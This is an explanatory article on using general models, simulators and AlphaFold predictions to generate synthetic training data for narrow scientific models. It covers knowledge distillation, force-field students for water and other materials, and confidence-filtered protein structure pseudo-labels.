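# Synthetic Data for Training Narrow Scientific AI Systems from General Models

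## What narrow scientific models are and why they are trained on generated data

A narrow scientific model is a machine-learning model that does well in one restricted scientific domain and is not expected to work outside it. Synthetic data are training examples that come from a model, a simulator or a set of formal rules instead of from observation or measurement. Researchers train narrow models on synthetic data when a domain has too few measured examples to train a small model directly, but a slower or broader system can generate synthetic ones. The practice has spread through chemistry, protein science, mathematics and statistics.

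### General and narrow models

Developers train a general model on a wide range of data so that it can serve many tasks. Large language models are general across nearly all subjects, while other models are general within one science. In simulations of atoms, for example, the general models are interatomic potentials, also called force fields. These functions take the elements and positions of a group of atoms and return the group's energy and the force on each atom. A simulation program uses the forces to calculate where the atoms will be a moment later, then calls the model again. The molecular training data for *UMA* (2025), a family of such models, span more than 80 chemical elements.

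*Distillation of atomistic foundation models across architectures and chemical domains* (Gardner, Thomas du Toit and colleagues, 2025) uses MACE-MP-0b3, a general force field that covers many elements, to train small, narrow models of liquid water at room temperature and pressure. The small models run more than ten times faster than the general one, and the fastest runs about a hundred times faster. On one graphics processor, the general model ran out of memory in simulations of more than about 1,000 atoms, while the fastest small model handled tens of millions. Speed matters because simulating one nanosecond in steps of one femtosecond takes a million calls to the model.

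These models are faster but work over a narrower range of conditions. A model that the same group trained for hydrogen under extreme pressure matched quantum-mechanical calculations almost perfectly at densities up to 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre, the upper limit of its starting data, but diverged from them at higher densities.

### Why measured data are scarce

Protein structures are among the best-organised measurements in science, but they are still few and expensive. To determine one by X-ray crystallography, a laboratory must clone the gene, get cells to express the protein, purify it, crystallise it and collect the diffraction data. RCSB PDB is the American data centre of the Protein Data Bank, the world's public archive of structures. Its *Impact* page assumes that regenerating one experimental structure would cost US$100,000 on average, which comes to more than US$20 billion for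 the whole archive. This is an assumption, but it is of the same order as an older estimate of about $70,000 for high-throughput laboratories, cited in *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*. The archive opened in 1971 and reached 250,441 entries in March 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone* (2026).

Reference answers for the energies and forces between atoms come mostly from calculation. The usual method is density functional theory (DFT), which approximately solves the quantum mechanics of the electrons. Chemists who train force fields treat its results as ground truth, the standard against which they judge predictions. These calculations take a lot of computing time. OMol25, a public collection of calculations on molecules, took 6.6 billion processor core-hours, according to *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations,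 and Models* (2025). *Zatom-2* (2026) puts the collection at more than 100 million calculations, so each took at most about 66 core-hours on average. The OMol25 team chose one of the most accurate variants of DFT that its computing resources allowed. A more accurate class exists, but at what the team calls "prohibitive computational cost".

A trained model is much faster than DFT. In the water project, the general model generated and labelled about 10,000 structures in three hours on a single mid-range graphics processor. At the OMol25 average, 10,000 reference calculations would take about 660,000 core-hours. The systems, hardware and DFT variants differ, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even after substantial corrections for these differences.

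The meaning of "synthetic" varies between fields. Gardner and colleagues reserve it for structures and labels that a learned model produces in place of the quantum-mechanical method. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies it to any training signal from an automated pipeline, including the result from a program that checks answers. A DFT energy is therefore ground truth for a chemist training a force field, but a simulator's output for one trying to predict a laboratory measurement.

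### Four choices

Whatever the science, anyone who trains a narrow model on generated data has to settle four matters.

The generated inputs determine the domain of the finished model. Gardner and colleagues began with 30 water structures from an existing dataset, repeatedly displaced the atoms, and slightly relaxed each new arrangement towards lower energy. In other fields, the inputs may be protein sequences, mathematical problems or simulator settings. The model being trained, called the student, can also supply inputs by making its own attempts for a teacher to correct.

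A label is the answer paired with an input, such as the energy of a given molecule. Labels may come from a general model (the teacher), a simulator, or a set of rules that generates each problem together with its answer. A pseudo-label is a label that a model predicts and developers then use as if it had been measured.

Generated data can be filtered with a verifier (a program, calculation or experiment that accepts or rejects an answer), a confidence threshold or a check for duplicates. Li and colleagues write the verifier as a test that returns 1 or 0 for each candidate answer, and the student model trains only on candidates that score 1. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this curation as equal in importance to generation, because raw output is noisy.

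The student model need not be the same kind of model as the teacher. For water, Gardner and colleagues fitted several kinds of model to the same generated data, from small neural networks to a much simpler mathematical form. The choice determined how fast and accurate the result was.

Most of these schemes share one training objective. The student should disagree with the teacher as little as possible, on average, over the generated inputs:

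$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\,d\big(f_\theta(x),\,g(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is one generated input, and $q$ is the distribution of inputs that remain after filtering. $g(x)$ is the teacher's label, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the student's prediction, where $\theta$ denotes all the student's adjustable parameters. The function $d$ measures the disagreement between the two. For energies and forces it is typically a squared difference, and for probabilities it is the cross-entropy, which grows as the student puts less probability where the teacher puts more. $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}$ is the average over inputs drawn from $q$, in practice the average over the training set. $L(\theta)$ is the resulting loss, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make it small.

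This formula includes neither the ground truth nor the range of cases the student will be used on. A student can therefore have $L$ close to zero and still be wrong, either because $g$ is wrong or because $q$ leaves out the cases that matter.

Fine-tuning and pruning also produce specialised models. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on measured or synthetic examples from the target domain, without changing its size. Pruning makes an existing model smaller by deleting parts of it, and does not in itself require new examples.

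### Distillation and temperature

Training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. The term goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). They worked on image and speech recognition and wanted to compress a large network, or the average of many networks, into one that took little computation to run. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) soon extended the term to any transfer from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one, and scientific users follow this wider sense.

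The original method concerns classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each possible class and turns the scores into probabilities. An ordinary training label gives only the right class, while the teacher's probabilities also rank the wrong ones. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a picture of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. This ranking contains much of what the teacher has learned about which things resemble each other. But a confident teacher assigns such tiny probabilities to the wrong classes, such as one in a million or one in a billion, that they barely affect the student's training.

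Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before they convert them:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, $q_i$ is the probability of that class (a different $q$ from the distribution of inputs above), and the sum runs over all classes so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a teacher gives three classes the scores 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2, the halved scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes is the same, but the two wrong classes now have a third of the total probability instead of an eighth, so errors in their relative probabilities add noticeably to the student's loss. A hard label of 1, 0, 0 would give the second and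 third classes the same probability.

The student trains at the same raised temperature but runs at temperature 1 after training. If true labels exist for some inputs, Hinton and colleagues add a second term to the loss that rewards the right answer, usually with a lower weight. They also multiply the soft-label term by $T^2$, because its gradients shrink as $1/T^2$. But the transfer inputs can be entirely unlabelled, which is why the method suits generated inputs.

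At high temperatures the procedure turns into something simpler. If $C$ is the cross-entropy cost, $v_i$ the teacher's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the teacher's probability, and $z_i$ and $q_i$ are now the student's score and probability, then the gradient that drives training is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}=\frac{1}{T}(q_i-p_i)\approx\frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i-v_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of classes. The approximation holds when $T$ is large compared with the scores and the scores of each model average zero. Its right-hand side is, up to a constant, the gradient of a squared difference, so the student is simply fitting the teacher's raw scores by least squares. A force-field student does much the same with energies and forces. Its targets are numbers from the start, and it needs no temperature.

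Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at temperature 20, it made 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its built-in tendency to answer "3" was too low. After the researchers raised that tendency by hand, it misread only 14, though this figure is optimistic because they chose the size of the correction on the test set itself. Even without the correction, the student recognised most examples of a digit missing from its training images, an ability it can only have got from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of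 other digits.

### Where the information comes from

It may look as if a small model trained on 10,000 invented structures is getting something for nothing. Li and colleagues set out the limit with a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be the part of the world under study, $D$ the data in hand and $Z$ the trained model. If training uses only $D$ and random numbers, then

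$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the data, for instance by sampling new examples from a model fitted to them, cannot raise the right-hand side. Random sampling produces a variety of candidates but adds no knowledge of which are right.

The bound loosens when something outside the loop takes part. Call it $S$: a verifier, an environment, or a fixed teacher with training of its own. The inequality becomes

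$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D)+I(X;S\mid D)$$

and the last term is whatever $S$ contains about $X$ that the data did not already hold. For a narrow scientific model this gives a short list of possible sources: the seed data, the teacher, the simulator and the verifier. Generated examples hold nothing about the world beyond what these contain. The signal must also stay put. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that they retrained repeatedly on its own verdicts, and which grew stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers in front of it had not changed. They report this from unfinished work and without figures, but it fits the theorem, since a judge that depends only on its earlier self is no longer an outside source.

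Taken alone, the inequality seems to rule out results that have been achieved. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games with no human games to learn from. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, and according to classical information theory, the large trained network contains almost no information beyond them. Finzi and colleagues attribute this puzzle to the theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out every consequence of the rules on demand and would gain nothing from having them written down, whereas an observer with limited computing power would gain a great deal. They propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a limited observer can extract from data, and show that computation can increase it. Higher epiplexity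 does not guarantee that data will be useful, because the measure ignores whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

DFT is a similar case. The positions of the atoms and the equations already determine the energy, so someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing new from a calculated value, but a chemist needs 66 core-hours of computation to get it. A student model trained on many such results can predict a close approximation in a fraction of a second, and this speedup is most of the benefit of synthetic data in the physical sciences. If a variant of DFT gets an energy wrong, however, training on more labels from that variant will not correct the error.

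The water project illustrates both parts. The general model had learned from a variant of DFT that takes less compute, and when Gardner and colleagues compared it with a better variant, its average error on each force component was 450 millielectronvolts per ångström. Fine-tuning on just 25 structures labeled with the better variant cut the error to 32. Those 25 structures and the general model's earlier training supplied the information. The 10,000 generated structures added none, but small models trained on them reached errors of 37 to 51. The same kinds of model trained directly on the 25 structures did worse in every case and could not run a stable simulation.

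## How a general force field trains a fast specialised one

Gardner and colleagues made their small water models in three steps designed to work with any general force field and any kind of student model. The reasons for each step come from how a force field calculates energies and forces.

### What a force field calculates

Most machine-learned force fields write the total energy as a sum of contributions, one per atom, and obtain the forces by differentiation:

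$$E=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i,\qquad \mathbf{F}_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of atoms, $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the position of atom $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is its contribution, which depends on the elements and positions of the atoms around it. The minus sign means each force points towards lower energy. A DFT calculation supplies the total energy and every force, so a structure of 192 atoms gives 577 numbers to train on, made up of one total energy and 576 force components (three per atom).

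Older force fields used formulas that experts chose by hand for one kind of substance. Machine-learned force fields, which first appeared almost two decades ago (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026, *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*), are fitted to DFT data instead. At first, each covered a narrow range of substances, and a new material needed a new set of DFT calculations.

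Chemists call a general force field an atomistic foundation model if it can simulate many substances with little or no further training. MACE-MP-0, for instance, has about 16 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 1.6 million structures from the Materials Project, a public database of materials. The term "foundation model" comes from research on language models, and its definition is unsettled. Creed and colleagues assess current force fields against five criteria from that research, including whether accuracy improves predictably with more data and whether a model keeps its old abilities when it gains new ones. They find that different models meet different criteria and none meets all five.

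This generality makes the model slower. A general model typically considers every neighbour within a cut-off distance of 6 ångströms of an atom (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the number of neighbours grows with the cube of that distance. A model for one substance can often use a shorter cut-off. Gardner and colleagues trained water models with cut-offs of 4.5 and 5.5 Å, and the two had very similar errors. A sphere of radius 4.5 Å has 42 percent of the volume of one of 6 Å, so a student with the 4.5 Å cut-off processes fewer than half as many neighbours.

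### The three steps

The first step is to fine-tune the general model. Gardner and colleagues divided an existing set of DFT calculations on liquid water into 25 structures for training, 5 for deciding when to stop training, and 1,563 for testing. Fine-tuning on the 25 structures cut the model's force error to 32 millielectronvolts per ångström (meV/Å).

In the second step, the fine-tuned model generates new structures and labels them. The usual way to get new structures is to run a simulation, but successive frames of a simulation are almost identical, so most of the computation goes into frames that add little. Gardner and colleagues instead grow a family tree from each starting structure. The program picks a parent from the tree, displaces its atoms at random and slightly deforms the box that holds them. It then moves the atoms a few steps along the forces that the model predicts, each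 step shorter than the last, and adds the result to the tree as a child. Without these last steps, many of the displaced atoms would be in positions too high in energy to occur in water. The program chooses structure $i$ as a parent with probability

$$P_i=\beta\,\frac{e^{-E_i/kT}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j/kT}}+(1-\beta)\,\frac{G_i}{\sum_j G_j}$$

where $E_i$ is the energy of the structure, $kT$ is the thermal energy at the chosen temperature, and $G_i$ is the generation, counted from 1 for the starting structure. The first term favours low energies, the second favours structures many generations from the start, and $\beta$ sets the balance.

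Suppose a tree holds one structure from each of the first three generations, and the third has an energy $kT$ above the other two. The first term alone would give probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and the second alone 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. With $\beta$ at one half, the combined probabilities are 0.29, 0.38 and 0.33. The tree therefore spreads outwards without filling up with implausible structures.

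Each new structure takes five calls to the model on average, at most a tenth as many as a simulation would need. The dataset also includes 50 isolated pairs of atoms for each combination of elements, at distances from near-collision to well beyond the length of a chemical bond.

The third step is to train the student on the generated structures and labels, without any DFT labels. Two of the water students, PaiNN and TensorNet, are graph neural networks (which pass information between neighbouring atoms) with about 40,000 parameters each. The other, ACE, is a simpler mathematical expansion in the positions of an atom's neighbours.

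| Model | Force error against DFT (meV/Å) | Speed relative to the general model |
|---|---|---|
| General model before fine-tuning | 450 | 1 |
| General model after fine-tuning | 32 | 1 |
| TensorNet student | 37 | over 10 |
| PaiNN student | 39 | over 10 |
| ACE student | 51 | about 100 |

The whole process took about 7.5 hours for the PaiNN student on one mid-range graphics processor: 30 minutes to fine-tune, 180 to generate and label the structures, and 230 to train the student. The students' accuracy rose with the number of generated structures and appeared to approach the teacher's. However, the students came slightly closer to DFT than Gardner and colleagues expected from the teacher's error.

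Distillation reduced the force error by up to 70 percent compared with training the same kinds of model directly on the small DFT set, which had only a few dozen structures. This comparison shows how much the general model contributes when DFT data are scarce, but not how a distilled student would compare with a model trained directly on thousands of DFT labels.

### Whether the simulations behave

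A force field can have a low average error and still produce wrong physics, because a simulation calls it millions of times and small errors can accumulate. Gardner and colleagues therefore simulated water at 300 kelvin with each student and compared the results with the teacher's and with experiment.

The PaiNN student almost exactly reproduced the teacher's distribution of distances between oxygen atoms, which agrees well with experiment. Its water was slightly less ordered than the teacher's. The ACE student made water slightly too much like ice. The first peak in its distance distribution was too high, so too many neighbouring molecules sat at the preferred distance. Its molecules also formed more six-membered rings and more often had the four hydrogen bonds typical of ice, two donated and two accepted. ACE was the fastest student, running ten times as fast as PaiNN, but that speed may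 not be worth the distortion in a study of water's structure.

The group tested hydrogen in the dense metallic liquid state thought to exist inside giant planets, at temperatures above 10,000 kelvin and pressures above 400 gigapascals. They fine-tuned another general model, MatterSim, on 100 structures with densities up to 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre and distilled it into a PaiNN student with a cut-off of only 2 Å. The student ran more than a hundred times faster than its teacher but agreed with DFT only within the range of densities used for fine-tuning. Three of the simulations at the highest pressures broke down within 10 picoseconds, even after the researchers cut the time step to a thousandth of a femtosecond. The calculations also left out the heating of the electrons, which can change the predicted volume by up to 10 percent at 50,000 kelvin, so matching DFT does not show that the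 student matches real hydrogen.

Porous silica gave a similar result. A student distilled from a third general model after fine-tuning on 25 structures matched the teacher on a porous glass with a density of 1.2 g/cm³. Below 1 g/cm³, where the pores are larger and more of the atoms lie on surfaces, the student's simulations became unphysical. The method worked better for methylammonium lead iodide, a solar-cell material. The student's root-mean-square force error was 32 meV/Å, compared with 29 for the teacher, and the orientations of the organic ions in the crystal had nearly the same distribution in both simulations.

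The hardest of these tests was a chemical reaction in acetone in which iodide replaces the chlorine in 2-chloropropane. The first fine-tuned teacher made an electrically charged intermediate too stable. The researchers then collected 315 structures through repeated rounds of simulation and retraining, and fine-tuned a newer general model on 150 of them. This teacher and its student both reproduced the expected reaction, but the teacher's simulation produced unphysical structures after 800 picoseconds and the student's after 600. Gardner and colleagues attribute both failures to high-energy arrangements that the teacher describes badly, such as chlorine and iodine close together. The student's force error on the test structures, 29 meV/Å, did not indicate that the simulations would fail.

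### Other signals from a teacher

Energies and forces are only part of what a developer can extract from a teacher. Amin, Raja and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Towards Fast, Specialized Machine Learning Force Fields*, use the energy Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the energy:

$$H_{jk}=\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial r_j\,\partial r_k}$$

where $r_j$ and $r_k$ are any two of the $3N$ coordinates of the atoms. Each entry gives the change in one force component, with its sign reversed, when one coordinate changes slightly. For 192 atoms the table has 576 rows and 576 columns, or more than 330,000 entries. Forces give the slope of the energy at one structure, while the Hessian also gives the curvature, and so carries information about nearby structures that are not in the training set.

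Amin and colleagues generate no new structures. They take existing DFT-labelled structures from one area of chemistry and train the student on two things at once:

$$L=L_{EF}+\lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{H}_{\text{teacher}}-\mathbf{H}_{\text{student}}\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{EF}$ is the squared error against the DFT energies and forces, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the teacher's signal. The teacher's Hessians need calculating only once, but the student's change throughout training, and a full one requires a separate pass through the network for each of its $3N$ rows. Each training step therefore compares only a few randomly chosen rows of the two Hessians. One row per step was enough, and using it multiplied the compute needed for training by 1.6 for one kind of student and by 2 for another.

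On 805 structures of amino acids in water, a PaiNN student trained only on the DFT labels had a force error of 50.1 meV/Å. Adding the teacher's Hessians cut this to 18.0, slightly below the teacher's 19.4, at about 21 times the teacher's speed. The student can be more accurate than its teacher because its energy and force labels still come from DFT and its task is much narrower. But on a complex of 148 atoms, the Hessians raised the force error of one kind of student from 8.4 to 9.9 meV/Å, and some other students predicted energies less accurately, probably because the Hessian term outweighed the energy term.

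A teacher's Hessians can also train a student with different physical constraints. JMP, a general model with up to 220 million parameters, saves memory by predicting forces directly instead of differentiating an energy. Its forces therefore need not be consistent with its energy, and in a simulation that should conserve energy, JMP's energy drifted. Amin and colleagues distilled it into a student that does differentiate its energy, and the student conserved energy for the full 100 picoseconds. The method needs a lot of reference data. Their training sets ranged from 600 to 36,150 structures, compared with 25 for water.

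A group of teachers can supply labels that the reference method lacks. Coupled-cluster theory is more accurate than DFT, but it takes so much computation that chemists mostly apply it to small molecules, and many coupled-cluster programs return energies without forces. In *Ensemble Knowledge Distillation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Matin, Shinkle and colleagues (2025) trained eight teachers on about 490,000 coupled-cluster energies for arrangements of small organic molecules. Each teacher had different random starting weights and a different split of the data. The researchers differentiated each teacher's predicted energy to estimate the forces, then trained the student on the coupled-cluster energies and the average of the eight force estimates. They gave the forces a high weight early in training and a low one towards the end, so that the coupled-cluster energies had the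 most influence on the final model.

In tests on molecules larger than those in the training set, these students had errors 10 to 30 percent lower than models of the same design trained on energies alone. A single student matched or beat the average of all eight teachers, using only one model's computation. Its simulations also failed less often. To check the generated forces, Matin and colleagues repeated the experiment with DFT energies, for which true forces were available but withheld from the students. The students' forces were more accurate than the teachers', though less accurate than those of a model trained on the true forces. The method adds the training of eight teachers but needs no new quantum-mechanical calculations. Unlike in the water project, the teachers here are themselves narrow models, and the main gain is in accuracy.

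The third signal is the local energies, the terms $\varepsilon_i$ in the sum above. A teacher already calculates them, so they require almost no extra computation, and they provide one energy label per atom instead of one per structure. But a standard DFT calculation returns only the total, so there are no reference values to check them against. The division is also partly arbitrary, because moving some energy from one atom's term to its neighbour's leaves the total unchanged. A student can use these labels only if it also calculates the total energy as a sum of local terms. Matin and colleagues judge that distillation from such intermediate outputs has had "limited success", and the case for local energies is weaker than for the other two signals.

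### Harder tests in 2026

Research published in 2026 applied the method to more difficult simulations and made some of the comparisons missing from the water project. *Distilling first-principles accuracy into compact machine learning potentials for condensed-phase chemistry* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used the displacement method on ice, starting with 400 DFT-labelled structures from simulations at 100 kelvin and adding 1,600 displaced copies. Two small MACE students reproduced the teacher's density to within 0.002 grams per cubic centimetre at 100 kelvin, and their errors stayed similarly small at 220 kelvin, outside the training conditions. When the same two designs were trained directly on the 400 structures, one's error roughly doubled at 220 kelvin and the other became unstable. An ACE student with only 5,296 parameters was unstable at 220 kelvin even after distillation, so the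 student that needed the least compute was too simple for this use.

The same group studied water molecules that split apart on a titanium dioxide surface. The teacher put the energy barrier to splitting at 5.5 kilocalories per mole, and so did a student about ten times faster. A model of the same size trained directly on the teacher's 1,000 DFT structures gave 4.6. The researchers then wanted to treat the atomic nuclei as quantum particles, which matters for hydrogen because it is so light. The standard technique replaces each nucleus with a ring of linked copies, and it reaches arrangements that an ordinary simulation rarely or never does. The student failed within femtoseconds. Chen and colleagues tried several remedies:

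| Student | Training structures | Result in quantum simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 8,000 from ordinary simulations | Unstable |
| Original design | 8,000 from quantum simulations | Unstable |
| Original design | 1,600 from quantum simulations and 6,400 displaced copies | Unstable |
| More flexible design | Quantum simulations only, no displaced copies | Unstable |
| More flexible design | 1,600 from quantum simulations and 6,400 displaced copies | Stable |

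The more flexible design was only about 3 percent slower. Neither the broader data nor the better student was enough alone. With both changes, the barrier fell to 3.5 kilocalories per mole, and the energy difference between intact and split water was 1.3, matching the value the researchers derived from a laboratory measurement. A developer whose student fails therefore cannot assume that more generated structures will fix the problem.

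Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling an atomistic foundation model is all you need*, compared training students on a general model's labels with training them on DFT labels. They tested 128 released versions of general models on 2,000 DFT-labelled structures and used the most accurate as the teacher, without fine-tuning it. For each of three materials systems, they trained one set of students on the teacher's labels and another on DFT labels for the same structures. The students trained on the teacher's labels had force errors 0.2, 3.9 and 14.1 percent higher in the three systems than those trained on DFT labels.

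The differences in physical behaviour were also mostly small. The two sets of students differed by at most 6.6 percent on heat flow between boron arsenide and gallium nitride, and by 2.8 percent on the tensile strength of a copper and diamond specimen. Both gaps were comparable to the scatter between students trained repeatedly on the same labels. The gap was far larger than the scatter in a more specific test, which measured the energy barrier that layers of copper atoms must overcome to slip past one another. The barrier was 174 millijoules per square metre with teacher labels and 162 with DFT labels.

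For copper and carbon, the student trained on DFT labels still had 2.6 times the teacher's force error, which suggests that the student's simplicity limits its accuracy more than the source of its labels does. This helps explain why correcting labels achieved little. Zhou and colleagues took the 10 percent of teacher labels on which four general models disagreed most and replaced them with DFT labels. The students then fitted the worst cases better, but their predictions of heat flow and strength did not consistently improve.

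The study shows that a good general model can replace DFT as the source of labels for many purposes, once a researcher has suitable structures. The training structures came mostly from existing DFT datasets, so the title's claim that distillation is "all you need" is too strong.

A student model can also have a low average error while predicting the forces on a few atoms very badly, as Liu, Wang and Shen (2026) showed for molten silica in *Foundation-Model Supervision of Distilled Potentials for Million-Atom Molecular Dynamics*. They reorganised the calculation of the teacher, a general MACE model, so that each additional atom needs 340 times less memory. One large graphics processor could then apply the teacher to every atom in a simulation that the student was running. In a simulation of about a million atoms, the student's overall force error stayed below the researchers' alarm threshold,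 but 1,140 atoms had force errors above 0.5 electronvolts per ångström, more than six times the overall error. Many of these atoms had too few neighbours of the other element.

Later in the run, pairs of oxygen atoms came within 0.82 Å of each other, where they should repel very strongly. The student pushed them apart with less than an eighth of the teacher's force. Only six atoms were badly wrong, and a random check of 1 percent of the simulation would have missed all of them 94 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues cut out small clusters of atoms, labelled them with the teacher and retrained the student. After two rounds on clusters from elsewhere in the melt, the student pulled the oxygen atoms together instead. Once the clusters included the close oxygen pairs, the student pushed them apart about as strongly as the teacher did. In a separate production run of water, one check every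 100 picoseconds took 1.3 percent of the running time, including associated overhead.

Such repairs bring the student closer to the teacher, and any improvement beyond that needs new reference calculations. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating interatomic potential development through student-driven exploration and reliability-aware distillation*, tested how best to use them. They fine-tuned a teacher on ten structures of crystalline aluminium oxide and used it to label 60 liquid and glassy structures, on which it was much less accurate. They then ran DFT on ten of the 60. When they put those ten DFT labels directly into the student's training set, its average force error was about 7.5 percent higher than that of a student trained only on DFT labels. When they instead retrained the teacher on the ten new calculations and had it relabel everything, the gap shrank to 0.2 percent,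 because the better teacher also improved the labels of the other 50 structures.

Dong and colleagues built this into a cycle in which the fast student runs the simulations that find new structures. Their program compares the atomic surroundings in each structure with those in the teacher's training data. The teacher labels familiar structures, while some of the unfamiliar ones are labelled with DFT and used in the teacher's next round of training. The cycle needed 140 to 494 DFT calculations for each of three materials, including a porous metal-organic framework. The student's exploration took 2.6 to 5.1 percent of the time the researchers estimate the teacher would have needed.

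## Predicted protein structures as training data

Structural biologists train models on predicted protein structures as well as experimental ones, because determining a new structure in the laboratory usually takes months. They use confidence scores to choose which predictions to trust. Simulating how even a moderate-sized protein folds takes too much computing time to be a routine source of labels, as DFT calculations are for force fields.

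### Many sequences, few structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are called residues once linked. Its sequence is the order of the residues, and its structure is the arrangement of the atoms after the chain has folded. Laboratories can read sequences in bulk from DNA but have to determine structures one at a time. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced the second version of DeepMind's structure prediction model. At the time, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, while biologists knew billions of sequences. One collection that the team helped build held 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families.

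Many of these sequences are near-copies of one another, but the imbalance remains after grouping them. *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures* (Hsu, Verkuil et al., 2022) reports more than 50 million clusters of sequences in a standard database and estimates that solved structures covered less than 0.1 percent of the known sequence space. Coverage of human proteins is much better, at 17 percent of all residues after decades of work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021).

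If two positions in a protein tend to change together during evolution, they are probably in contact in the folded chain. AlphaFold 2 therefore takes as input both the protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences, mostly from other organisms. In CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict structures not yet made public, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The public AlphaFold Database now holds more than 214 million predicted structures.

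### A score for each residue

AlphaFold 2 gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This score is a prediction of lDDT, which measures how well the distances between nearby atoms in a predicted structure agree with those in the experimental one. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that the network learns to predict the lDDT of its own output during training. It can then estimate its accuracy on proteins whose structures nobody has solved, which makes its predictions usable as pseudo-labels.

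Jumper and colleagues checked the score on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. The best straight-line fit was

$$\text{lDDT}=0.997\times\text{pLDDT}-1.17$$

A chain with a confidence score of 90 has a true accuracy score of about 89 on average. The correlation between the two scores was 0.76, which leaves about two-fifths of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Confidence therefore predicts the average accuracy of a large batch of structures much more reliably than the accuracy of a single one.

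The confidence score can be much lower than the actual accuracy, as it was for one domain of an RNA polymerase of 2,180 residues in the contest. The prediction that Jumper and colleagues submitted had a confidence of 82.8 for that domain and an accuracy of 83.3 on the contest's 100-point scale. An improved version of the system produced a prediction with an accuracy of 82.3 but a confidence of only 64.1. A filter with a confidence threshold of 70 would have kept the first prediction and discarded the second.

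A high score also does not mean that a protein has only one shape. LmrP, a transporter in the same contest, alternates between a form that opens towards the inside of the cell and one that opens outwards. AlphaFold 2's first five predictions were nearly identical. The team obtained the other form only by cutting the alignment to 30 sequences and supplying known structures in that form as templates. A pseudo-label taken from the ordinary output would have recorded only one form.

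Many proteins contain intrinsically disordered regions, stretches of chain with no fixed structure, which often receive low confidence scores. DeepMind (2021) advises against interpreting regions that score below 50, except as a possible sign of disorder. Removing low-confidence residues from a training set therefore removes many disordered regions along with the failed predictions.

### Self-distillation in AlphaFold 2

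In self-distillation, the teacher and the student have the same design. Jumper and colleagues trained a network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB). They then used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences from Uniclust30, a database of clustered sequences. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 percent of its examples from the predictions and 25 percent from the PDB.

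The semi-supervised learning overview *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* describes how the team selected and filtered the predictions. The sequences had to be more than 200 and at most 1,024 residues long, with at least 200 related sequences in the alignment. The filter did not use pLDDT. It used the network's predictions of the distance between each pair of residues, which take the form of a probability for each range of distances. The confidence of residue $i$ is

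$$c_i=\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_{ij}\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_r p(r)\ln\frac{p(r)}{q(r)}$$

$N_i$ is the set of residues within 128 positions of $i along the chain, and $p_{ij}$ is the predicted distribution of the distance $r$ between residues $i$ and $j$. The reference $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the typical distribution for two residues the same number of positions apart in the chain, estimated from 1,000 random sequences. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ.

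Suppose three distance ranges have reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the network has little specific evidence about a pair and predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.03. If it predicts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.65. The team excluded from the loss any residue whose average divergence was below 0.5, so a protein could still contribute its more confidently predicted parts. The score measures how specific a prediction is, so a wrong prediction can still score highly.

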